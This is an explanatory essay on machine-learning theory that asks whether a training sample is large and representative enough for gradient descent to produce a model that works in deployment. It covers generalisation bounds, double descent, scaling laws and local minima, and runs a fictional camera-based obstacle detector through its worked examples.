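# Whether a training sample is large and representative enough for gradient descent to find a model that works in deployment

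## The question, its terms and its premises

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples with known answers and adjust a model until its own answers match them. The model here is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as "obstacle ahead". Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the error on the examples. People then use the network on cases that are not among the examples. They assume that there were enough examples, and that these were similar enough to the world, for the parameters that gradient descent finds to work on the new cases too.

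That assumption combines several claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. An engineer may have too few images, or plenty of images but an optimiser that gets stuck, or a model that works in July but not in January.

A fictional company trains a camera-based obstacle detector for cars on 10,000 road images, 100 of which (1%) show roads at night. When customers drive the cars, 30% of the scenes are at night, and one in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry.

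### The terms

A loss is a number that scores one answer against the truth. The simplest loss for the detector is 1 for an image it gets wrong and 0 for an image it gets right. Gradient descent can't use this loss, because a tiny change in one parameter usually changes no answers and so leaves the loss the same. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute and count errors afterwards.

Training loss, which statisticians call empirical risk, is the average loss on the training sample. A detector that gets 100 of its 10,000 training images wrong has a training loss of 0.01. Population risk is the expected loss on a new case from a stated distribution. For the detector, it is the share of errors it would make over an endless supply of new images from that distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between training loss and population risk on the training distribution. *Optimization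 Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) introduces its algorithms as ways to reduce empirical risk, but describes expected risk, its term for population risk, as the "true measure of interest".

The training distribution is the probability distribution the examples came from. Here it reflects the roads, hours and weather in which the makers drove their camera cars, and 1% of its scenes are at night. The deployment distribution describes the cases the model is used on, 30% of which are at night. Most of the theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently. Consecutive frames from a single drive are not independent, so 10,000 of them would carry much less information than 10,000 separate scenes.

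Nobody can compute population risk, because that would take an endless supply of examples. Engineers estimate it with a held-out test set, a batch of labelled examples that they keep out of training. For the detector, this might be another 2,000 images from the same camera cars, about 20 of them taken at night.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the update rule of gradient descent, which in slightly lighter notation is

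w ← w − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w is the list of parameters, n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the loss on example i with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter. The small positive number η sets the length of the step. If raising some parameter would raise the detector's average loss over the 10,000 images, the step lowers that parameter. Stochastic gradient descent needs less computation per step because it estimates the slope of the average loss from one randomly chosen example or, in practice, a small batch.

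The steps of gradient descent shrink toward zero as it approaches a point where the gradient is zero. One such point is a local minimum, a parameter setting that no small change improves, although a setting farther away may have a lower loss. Another is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y.

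Two one-parameter curves in *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, show how a finite sample can change where gradient descent stops. The smooth curve x·cos(πx) stands for population risk, and the same curve with a ripple added, 0.2·cos(5πx), stands for training loss. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, the smooth curve has one minimum, near 1.09. The textbook uses the example to show that the lowest point moves, in this case to about 1.0 on the rippled curve. The rippled curve also has two extra dips, near 0.65 and 1.32. Gradient descent on the rippled curve, with small steps from x = 0.5, stops at 0.65, although the smooth curve is still falling there.

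### The assumption as an argument

Spelled out, the case for trusting the trained detector has five premises:

1. The sample is large enough for training loss to track population risk on the training distribution.
2. Gradient descent reaches a point of low training loss, and minima that sampling created do not trap it.
3. The point it reaches also does well on fresh data from the training distribution.
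4. A good average is good enough, rare cases included.
5. The deployment distribution is the training distribution.

If all five premises hold, the detector will work in deployment. Even if premise 5 is false, the detector may still work on roads at night, because what it learned from daytime data happens to apply there too. A false premise removes a reason to expect the detector to work, but doesn't show that it will fail.

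Premise 2 already assumes more than general theory guarantees for neural networks. According to course notes from the University of Washington, gradient descent with a suitable step size lowers the loss until the gradient is near zero, but it is then computationally difficult to tell whether the point is near a saddle, a local minimum or the global minimum. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a recent review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise states that reaching zero gradient does not by itself limit how far the training loss is above its lowest attainable value.

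The premise does not require gradient descent to find the exact minimum of the training loss, though. Bottou and Bousquet observe that training loss only approximates population risk, so minimising it very precisely has little benefit. An engineer with plenty of data but limited computing time may do better to stop early and process more examples.

### When premise 3 comes free

A low training loss implies a low population risk only for models whose training loss tracks their population risk. Premise 3 can look like a restatement of premise 1 if we overlook which models premise 1 covers.

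If a detector is fixed before any images are collected, the law of large numbers implies that its error rate on 10,000 independent images will be close to its long-run error rate. But gradient descent chooses the detector after the images are collected, based on how well it scores on them, so this guarantee no longer applies. Uniform convergence still applies after that choice because it guarantees that the two error rates are close for every model in the class at once.

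Simovici, in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, calls a sample ε-representative if the training loss of every model in the class lies within ε of its population risk. Write L for training loss and R for population risk on the training distribution. Let s be the model with the lowest training loss in the class and c the model with the lowest population risk. Then

R(s) ≤ L(s) + ε ≤ L(c) + ε ≤ R(c) + 2ε

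The outer inequalities hold because the sample is representative, and the middle one because no model in the class has a lower training loss than s. So s is at most 2ε worse than the best the class can offer. If gradient descent stops at a training loss ρ above the minimum, the same steps give 2ε + ρ. For a detector with ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, that is at most 2.5 percentage points more errors than the best network of its kind would make. Premises 1 and 2 have then delivered premise 3, at least relative to the best model in the class. (How many examples a given ε takes depends on how rich the class is.)

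The step that covers "every model in the class" fails for large networks. These networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the sample exactly. An overparameterised network can fit even random labels perfectly, so its class includes models with no errors on the sample and chance performance everywhere else. In a two-way task the gap for these models is about one half, so ε would have to be about that large, which guarantees nothing better than chance.

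Uniform convergence can fail even when it is required only over the models that gradient descent returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed such cases in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. In the simplest, each input has a few coordinates that carry the class and a very large number that hold random noise. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step over the sample. The resulting classifier generalises well. On a new input, the signal coordinates contribute 4 units to the output in the correct direction, while the noise contributes almost nothing because it is nearly unrelated to the noise in the sample.

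Flipping the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a second set that is exactly as likely to be drawn. The signal still contributes its 4 units, but each example's noise now contributes about 32 units in the wrong direction, because the gradient step added the original noise to the weights, so the classifier gets every example in the flipped set wrong.

A uniform convergence bound must hold on nearly all probable samples, and the few it excludes must be the same for every model, so it cannot exclude a different bad sample for each classifier. The tightest such bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the classifier's small true error, so it guarantees only that the error is below roughly 100%.

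The same paper also reports the effect in a trained neural network. The network had two layers and 100,000 hidden units, and it learned to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point.

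The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The result is also consistent with the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reconciles the two by noting that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, roughly the ability to succeed whatever the distribution, but may still be unable to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution, which is the open question for deep networks.

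So premise 3 needs its own support. One candidate is algorithmic stability, the property that replacing a single training example barely changes the resulting model's loss. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) argues that for most iterative optimisers, stability can give a tighter bound than uniform convergence, which is often loose. Other researchers look for support in a feature of the minimum, such as its flatness. In practice, most engineers rely on the held-out test set, which they can use without a theory of why the model generalises. The detector is fixed before it is tested on those 2,000 images, so the law of large numbers applies again.

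### Where the error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet split the excess error of a trained model into three parts, and a change of distribution adds a fourth. Let b be the best conceivable predictor on the training distribution, of any form, and g the model that gradient descent returns. Keep c and s as above, and write Q for population risk on the deployment distribution. Then

Q(g) − R(b) = [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(s) − R(c)] + [R(g) − R(s)] + [Q(g) − R(g)]

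The intermediate terms cancel, so this identity holds for any network. From left to right, the brackets give the error added by the limits of the model class, the finite sample, imperfect optimisation, and the shift from training to deployment.

Suppose the finished detector errs on 2% of day scenes and 20% of night scenes. Its error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 2.2%, on the training distribution and 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.4%, in deployment. Suppose also that, on the training distribution, the best conceivable predictor errs on 0.5% of scenes, the best network in the class on 0.8%, and the network with the lowest training loss on 2.0%. The four parts of the excess error are then 0.3, 1.2, 0.2 and 5.2 percentage points. Three quarters of the excess comes from the shift, and better optimisation could remove almost none of the excess.

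Premises 2 and 3 together cover the limits of the model class, though no premise is explicitly about them. If gradient descent returns a network with low population risk, the class must contain such a network.

The error due to the finite sample falls under premise 1 where uniform convergence holds, and under premise 3 where it does not. In an overparameterised network, many parameter settings reach zero training loss, so the model s is not unique. Some of these settings may generalise far better than others, and the size of this error then depends on which one gradient descent reaches.

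Premise 2 concerns the optimisation part, which has two definitions. Jiao and colleagues define it on training loss, as L(g) − L(s), so it can never be negative. In the identity above it is a difference in population risk, which can be negative because a network that stops short of the minimum training loss sometimes does better on fresh data. Many theoretical analyses assume that training finds the exact minimum, so their guarantees apply to s, which nobody has shown to be the same as g.

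Premise 4 concerns how performance is measured, so it governs none of the four parts. R and Q are both averages. Missing every overturned lorry adds at most 0.0001 (0.01 percentage points) to a detector's deployment risk, which is too little for any plausible test of average error to detect. Whether such a detector is good enough depends on how much harm a collision does, which the 0–1 loss leaves out.

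The shift belongs to premise 5. Part of the 5.2 points may be unavoidable, since night scenes are harder for any camera and the split counts that difficulty as shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the premise as an implicit contract that most machine learning systems are guaranteed to perform well only if training and test distributions are identical. It calls this condition "difficult to check and rare in practice". Its main worry is silent failure, as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

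The usual check, testing on held-out images, does not help either. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes models that look excellent by test-set accuracy but fail badly in deployment when the data change. The detector's 2,000 held-out images came from the same camera cars as its training images, so its makers would measure an error rate of around 2.2%, while the rate in customers' cars was 7.4%.

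## How large a sample has to be

Premise 1 requires a sample large enough for training loss to track population risk. The size needed depends on how many different models training could have returned. It is smallest when there is only one candidate, such as a detector the engineers chose before collecting any images.

### Counting models

Measure the fixed detector h by the 0–1 loss, and suppose the n images are independent. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold. Take the quantity exp(λn(L(h) − R(h))), for any positive λ, and the threshold exp(λnε). The quantity reaches the threshold exactly when training loss exceeds population risk by ε or more. Because the images are independent, its mean is a product of n factors, one per image, and a lemma of Hoeffding's limits each factor to exp(λ²/8). The probability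 is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

P(|L(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If the engineers accept a failure probability of δ, they need n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) images. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is about 740 images, enough to know one detector's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving ε quadruples the number, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 920 images.

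Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, which makes it pessimistic when errors are rare. For the 2,000 held-out road images it gives a margin of 3 points. Yet if the detector's true error rate is 2.2%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. (Rare failures such as the overturned lorry need a separate calculation.)

Training chooses among many models, and any of them might look better on the sample than it is. The union bound covers this: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a finite class H containing |H| models, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of |H|, and the requirement becomes

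n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²)

With ε and δ still at 0.05, choosing among a million models takes about 3,500 images, less than five times as many as checking one. Each doubling of the number of models adds about 139 images. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings, or 32 million doublings, so the formula gives a sample size of about 4.4 billion images. The company's 10,000 images would be enough for a model with at most two such weights.

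When weights vary continuously, the class is infinite and the union bound no longer applies directly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of models with the number of ways the class can label a sample. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is three. For a class of VC dimension v, the number of labellings of n points grows only like n to the power v once n exceeds v. A sample of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then enough for uniform convergence. The VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the sample size given by this bound is also enormous for large networks.

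### What the counts miss

Those sample sizes are sufficient, but practice shows that they are far from necessary. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With the true labels, the network fitted the training set perfectly and classified more than 85% of test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for CIFAR-10's ten classes.

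Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and number of images, so a bound computed from these alone must allow for a gap of 90 points even when the labels are real. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the weakness of such bounds largely to the very large number of parameters in modern networks.

In many experiments, test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the sample, then falls again as the model grows beyond that size. This pattern, called double descent, means that a bigger model doesn't always need more data, contrary to what classical counts suggest. The cause is easiest to see by varying the sample size in linear regression with 100 features. With 50 examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and choosing the smallest coefficients is fairly harmless. With about 100 examples, only one set fits exactly, and it often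 needs huge coefficients to reproduce all the noise. With 1,000 examples, no set fits exactly, and the noise largely averages out.

The same mechanism means that adding data can raise test error. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables, the noise has variance 1 and the squares of the true coefficients sum to 4. The expected excess squared error rises from 3.0 with 50 examples to 10.4 with 90, then falls to 1.0 with 200 and 0.1 with 1,000. A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients removes this peak in error. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) reports a similar effect in translation networks, where training on 4.5 times as many sentences raised the test loss of intermediate-sized networks. Worse results after doubling a sample may therefore come from such a peak rather than from bad data.

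### Bounds that count bits

The union bound gives every model in the class an equal share of the failure probability. Shares can also be unequal: before seeing the data, the engineer can give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). One way to choose the weights is to write each model as a string of bits such that no string is the beginning of another. A model with a string of K bits then gets the weight 2 to the power −K. Hoeffding's inequality now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model at once,

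R(h) ≤ L(h) + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

In this bound, the required sample size grows with the description length of the model that training returned, regardless of how many other models the network could have represented. A network with a great many weights may still have a short description if it has learned a simple rule.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) defines the risk of such a distribution as the average risk of the models in it. The penalty depends on how far this distribution is from a prior distribution. Only the prior has to be independent of the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the bound holds however the model is selected, so it applies to gradient descent without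 any analysis of its path.

The bound is still weak for the detector. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits guarantees that population risk exceeds training loss by at most 19 percentage points. At about 7,200 bits the limit reaches 50 points, a guarantee no better than guessing in a two-way task. If the detector has a million weights, 7,200 bits is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. The company could do better by starting from a network that others had trained on different data, because the description then only needs to cover the change. The reinforcement-learning paper compresses parameter updates for the same reason.

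Bounds of this kind have nevertheless become informative for real networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the progress from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound by searching for the distribution over weights that minimised it, to 2022, when a compression method put the error of a classifier for ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training images, at no more than 40.9%. However, most of these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomised version of the trained network.

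Language models are a more favourable case because they train on so much data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 11 nats.

Tokens in a document depend on one another, which breaks the independence assumption. Treating whole documents as the examples would restore it, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful bound would then require compression so severe that it cripples the model. They instead bound the average loss that the model would have if each training token were drawn afresh,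 given the text before it. The excess of this loss over training loss is at most

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the model's description length per training token, in nats. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, so the bound is tighter when this variance is low, unlike a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The term √(2C) accounts for the loss added by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, which keeps the loss bounded. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding each weight to a few bits.

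In the paper's example, each weight takes 3 bits and there are 20 training tokens per parameter, so C is about 1/9. The four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to about 1.8. Training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. That is equivalent to an even choice among some 45 tokens, which is far better than a choice among 50,000 but much worse than the 7 or so that correspond to the training loss. Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the bound improved with model size. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked after its weights were rounded.

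*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions of models by recording how they were trained. A student network generates candidate training text, and a teacher network that learns from real data selects which candidates the student trains on. Anyone who has the student's starting point, its update rule and the random seed can repeat the training from a list of the teacher's selections. Each selection takes few bits to record when the teacher and student already agree. The method needs about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In the formula above, with the same illustrative values and no rounding, this would reduce the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7.

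The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, so the bound tightened with scale. When the researchers instead trained for several passes over a fixed 100 million tokens, the description grew faster than the training loss fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass, so repeating the same text did not substitute for a larger sample.

These are the most informative guarantees for large networks so far, but their scope is limited. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text. Both papers bound the loss on fresh tokens that follow contexts from the training text, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that generalization from there to entirely new sequences still needs explaining.

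### Too little data without any traps

A network can do badly on fresh data because the training sample was too small or because gradient descent settled in a poor local minimum. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so if gradient descent fails on a convex training loss, a poor local minimum can't be the cause.

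*The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) shows that gradient descent can fail when a model has as many parameters as there are training examples. The paper studies full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all n examples. The loss is convex and of limited steepness, and the d parameters form a vector of length at most 1. For common choices of step size and number of steps, there are distributions for which the trained model's expected loss on new examples from the same distribution exceeds the lowest attainable by an amount of order d/n + 1/√n, up to a constant cap. If d is at least as large as n, this excess can therefore stay above a fixed amount however large both become. An earlier upper bound of the same order applies to every method that minimises training loss, so in the worst case gradient descent is no better than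 an arbitrary minimiser.

The construction uses an idea of Feldman's. A simplified version starts with 2 to the power n directions in parameter space, no two of them close together, which fit in about 6n dimensions. On each example, parameter vectors along a random half of the directions have loss 1, and those along the other half have loss 1/2. Any given direction has loss 1/2 on all n training examples with probability 2 to the power −n, so on average one direction does. That is the lowest possible training loss, but the direction has loss 1 on a fresh example half the time, so its population risk is 3/4. Setting all the parameters to zero would give a loss of 1/2 on every example.

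With so many candidates, one will probably look good by luck, which is the problem the union bound guards against. But gradient descent starts at zero, where this loss is already at its minimum. Livni therefore adds terms with kinks, where the algorithm can follow any of several slopes. These slopes move the parameters, a few coordinates at a time, toward the direction that the sample does not penalise.

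One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example for a single step and then discards it. The current parameters do not depend on the next example, so the slope on that example is, on average, the slope of the population risk. The algorithm therefore in effect descends the population risk, with noise. Full-batch gradient descent loses this property after its first step, because the parameters then depend on the same examples used to compute the next slope. For convex losses with slope at most 1, one-pass stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size has an expected excess risk of at most 1/√n after n examples. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01, regardless of the number of parameters.

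Some minimisers in Feldman's example generalise and others overfit, so the example doesn't rule out that a typical minimiser generalises. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with 6n parameters, where n is the number of training examples. With probability at least one half, the training loss has a single minimiser, and it overfits. In that case, every parameter setting whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also overfits, whichever optimiser finds it. For 10,000 examples, that margin is about one millionth.

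The problem is still learnable. One-pass stochastic gradient descent succeeds, and so does minimising the training loss plus a penalty of strength about 1/√n on the squared length of the parameter vector. The penalised solution has a training loss up to about 1/√n above the minimum, and its excess population risk is of the same order. Minimising the training loss precisely is harmful here, whereas Bottou and Bousquet advise only that it has little benefit. Long training also carries a risk, because gradient descent can overfit badly once the step size multiplied by the number of steps reaches order n^(3/2). For 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, this takes around a hundred million passes over the sample, ignoring constants.

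Few real tasks are likely to resemble these constructions closely. Burla and Livni stress that their result shows that a bad problem exists, not that minimisers fail on every convex problem. The examples in their construction share almost no structure, so nothing learned from one direction carries over to another. Road images share a lot of structure, so a feature that separates vehicles from tarmac in thousands of scenes usually does so in the next one too. The random-label experiment is closer to these constructions, because the network can only memorise. Livni's construction also depends on kinks in the loss, and full-batch gradient descent is known to be stable over longer training when the loss is smooth.

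This is a reason for optimism about real data, but not a theorem. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which resembles the one-pass method, but their losses are not convex, so the 1/√n guarantee does not apply. The constructions do show that a low training loss and the absence of bad local minima are not enough, even together, to guarantee a low population risk. A separate question is whether a non-convex training loss has its minima in the same places as the population risk.

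### Scaling laws

Engineers who need to decide how much data to collect rarely calculate any of these bounds. They train models on samples of increasing size, measure the loss on held-out data and fit a curve. When the curve has a regular form that they can extend to larger samples, they call it a scaling law. For language models, the most widely used form is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 after training more than 400 models:

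loss(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite sample. Minimising the total loss for a fixed amount of computation gives the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter used in the compression bounds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation.

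Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, provide a recent fit. They trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens from a high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a collection of mostly English web text. The Chinchilla law fitted poorly when the model or the sample was very large or very small. A newer form from *Skaling* (2026) worked better:

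loss(N, D) = 1.03 + (23,430/N^0.491 + 4,630/D^0.350)^0.41

The outer exponent lets the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. The researchers left the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the fit and then predicted its losses, with a typical error of 0.0056 using this form and 0.0174 using Chinchilla. According to the fitted formula, doubling the training text of a one-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers its loss by only about 0.05 nats. The scaling law can detect an improvement that small but comes with no guarantee, while a compression bound with a slack of 0.7 nats is too loose to detect it.

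Ajroldi and colleagues measured all these losses on a common held-out set of 0.838 billion tokens, apparently from the same source as the training text, so the law describes population risk on the training distribution. It does not predict the loss on legal contracts or medical notes, where the constants, and possibly the form of the curve, may differ.

Loss falls slowly as the amount of training data grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared three training recipes and estimated data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Ajroldi and colleagues' Chinchilla fit gives 0.25. At an exponent of 0.25, halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes 16 times as much data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without the irreducible loss, E, can easily understate the exponents by more than a factor of two. The 16-fold figure also assumes that the added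 text is new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accounts for reused text by converting each reused token into an equivalent amount of new text.

Extending the curve beyond the data is the riskiest step. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure, which starts a local optimiser from many points and keeps the best result, to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other curves that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, these curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

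Part of the disagreement arose because the optimiser missed the best fit, even with only five parameters to find. But better optimisation does not always remove the disagreement. On an artificial data set, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Ajroldi and colleagues claim success only for extrapolation over roughly a factor of ten.

The detector's makers could draw such a curve themselves. Suppose they train on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images and measure error rates of 3.7%, 2.8% and 2.2% on their 2,000 held-out images. A curve that levels off at 1.0% fits all three points. A curve that keeps falling toward zero fits the first and last points, and predicts 57 errors at the middle one, where the makers counted 56. For 160,000 images, the first curve predicts an error rate of 1.2% and the second 0.8%. A difference of one error is too small to show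 which curve is right, so the makers would need a larger test set or more training runs to estimate how much the extra 150,000 images would lower the error rate.

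## Whether the sample's local minima match those of the distribution

Under Premise 2, gradient descent reaches a point of low training loss without getting trapped in minima created by sampling. Collecting more images helps avoid these minima, but even with a large sample, the training loss can differ in shape from the population risk. The population risk may also have poor local minima, which no amount of data removes.

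### How a sample creates minima

Uniform convergence limits the gap between training loss and population risk, but gradient descent follows slopes, and two curves that are close together can have very different slopes. In the rippled curve from Dive into Deep Learning, the ripple 0.2·cos(5πx) changes the height by at most 0.2 but the slope by up to π, or about 3.1. The smooth curve is never steeper than about 2.4 on the way down to its minimum, so the ripple can cancel its slope. This happens at x = 0.65, where gradient descent stops.

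Closeness in height does limit how deep such a trap can be. Suppose the training loss L and the population risk R differ by at most ν everywhere, and suppose some path from the parameter setting a leads downhill on R all the way. Then at any point x on the path

L(x) ≤ R(x) + ν ≤ R(a) + ν ≤ L(a) + 2ν

So the training loss along the path never rises more than 2ν above its starting value. For the rippled curve, this limit is 0.4, and the barrier on the far side of the dip at 0.65 is about 0.05.

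Sampling can nevertheless create many of these shallow minima. In deep learning, the training loss may have exponentially many of them even when the population risk is well-behaved and smooth almost everywhere, according to *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018). Plain gradient descent with small steps stops in shallow minima as well as deep ones.

### When the stationary points match

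Ruling out false minima requires the sample's loss to be close to the distribution's in slope and curvature as well as height. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) proved in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that a large enough sample ensures this. Their result uses the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A stationary point with no zero eigenvalues is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a saddle if some are positive and others negative.

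Let p be the number of parameters and n the number of independent examples. Once n is at least C·p·ln p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every parameter vector w in a ball of fixed radius satisfies

‖∇L(w) − ∇R(w)‖ ≤ τ·√(C·p·ln n / n)

The Hessians of L and R differ by at most τ² times the same square root. The number τ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, and C depends on δ, τ and the radius of the ball.

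The theorem assumes that extreme gradients are no more common across examples than under a Gaussian distribution, and it places a somewhat weaker condition on extreme curvatures. The curvature must also change gradually as the parameters change, which excludes the 0–1 loss and any loss with kinks.

Matching the stationary points requires one more assumption, about the population risk alone. Its gradient must be longer than some ε on the edge of the ball, and wherever the gradient is no longer than ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian must have absolute value at least some γ. Mei and colleagues call such a function strongly Morse. The condition rules out flat valleys and nearly flat plateaus.

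Suppose that, in one dimension, the sample is large enough that the training and population slopes differ by less than ε/2 and their curvatures by less than γ/2. Where the population slope exceeds ε in size, the training slope cannot be zero. Across each remaining interval, the population slope either rises steadily from −ε to ε around a minimum or falls steadily from ε to −ε around a maximum. Around a minimum, the training slope starts below −ε/2 and ends above ε/2. It rises throughout because its curvature has the same sign as the population's, so it crosses zero exactly once.

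The same holds in p dimensions. If n is at least 4C·p·ln n times the larger of τ²/ε² and τ⁴/γ², the stationary points of L and R correspond one to one, minima to minima and saddles to saddles. The points in each pair are within (2τ/γ)·√(C·p·ln n / n) of each other, though this may require a somewhat larger sample. Quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves this bound.

Mei and colleagues applied the theorem to three statistical models. The closest to a neural network is a single unit that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve to give a probability, with squared error as the loss. This loss is not convex, but under mild conditions its population risk has only one stationary point. When n is of order d·log d, where d is the number of inputs, the training loss also has only one local minimum. Gradient descent approaches it exponentially fast, and the number of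 steps needed does not depend on d. Another model, a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, has two equally good minima that differ only in which cluster comes first, and the training loss has two corresponding minima.

To test the single-unit result, the researchers drew 100 artificial data sets for each combination of n and d, and ran gradient descent from ten random starts on each. They counted a data set as a success if all ten runs ended at practically the same point. The success rate rose quickly from 0 to 1 as n passed roughly d·log d.

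The constants in the theorem probably make it overstate how many examples are needed. With C and τ set to 1 and ε and γ set to 0.1, the theorem requires about 62,000 examples for a model with 14 parameters. But on a real data set of 690 credit records with 14 attributes each, runs from different starting points converged to the same point.

### A constant number of examples per parameter

For a million parameters, the factor ln p is about 14. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, removed this factor for models in which the inputs are Gaussian and the label and the prediction each depend on the input only through a weighted sum. For these models, a constant number of examples per parameter can be enough, though the constant depends on the loss and the noise.

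Montanari and Saeed count local minima instead of comparing gradients everywhere. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of local minima of a random function in a region. The formula multiplies the probability density of a zero gradient at each point by the average absolute value of the Hessian's determinant given a zero gradient there, then integrates over the region. The determinant is counted as zero whenever the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Montanari and Saeed bound the expected number by exp(−nΦ), where n is the number of training examples and Φ depends on properties of the minimum such as its training loss and its distance from the true parameters. If Φ is positive for some combination of these properties, the expected number of minima with those properties shrinks exponentially with n. By Markov's inequality, the training loss is then very unlikely to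 have even one such minimum when n is large.

Above a certain ratio of examples to parameters, Φ is zero for only one combination. All the local minima that the theorem covers then have almost the same training loss and the same distance from the truth, so it hardly matters which one gradient descent finds. The researchers expect there is only one such minimum, but have not proved it.

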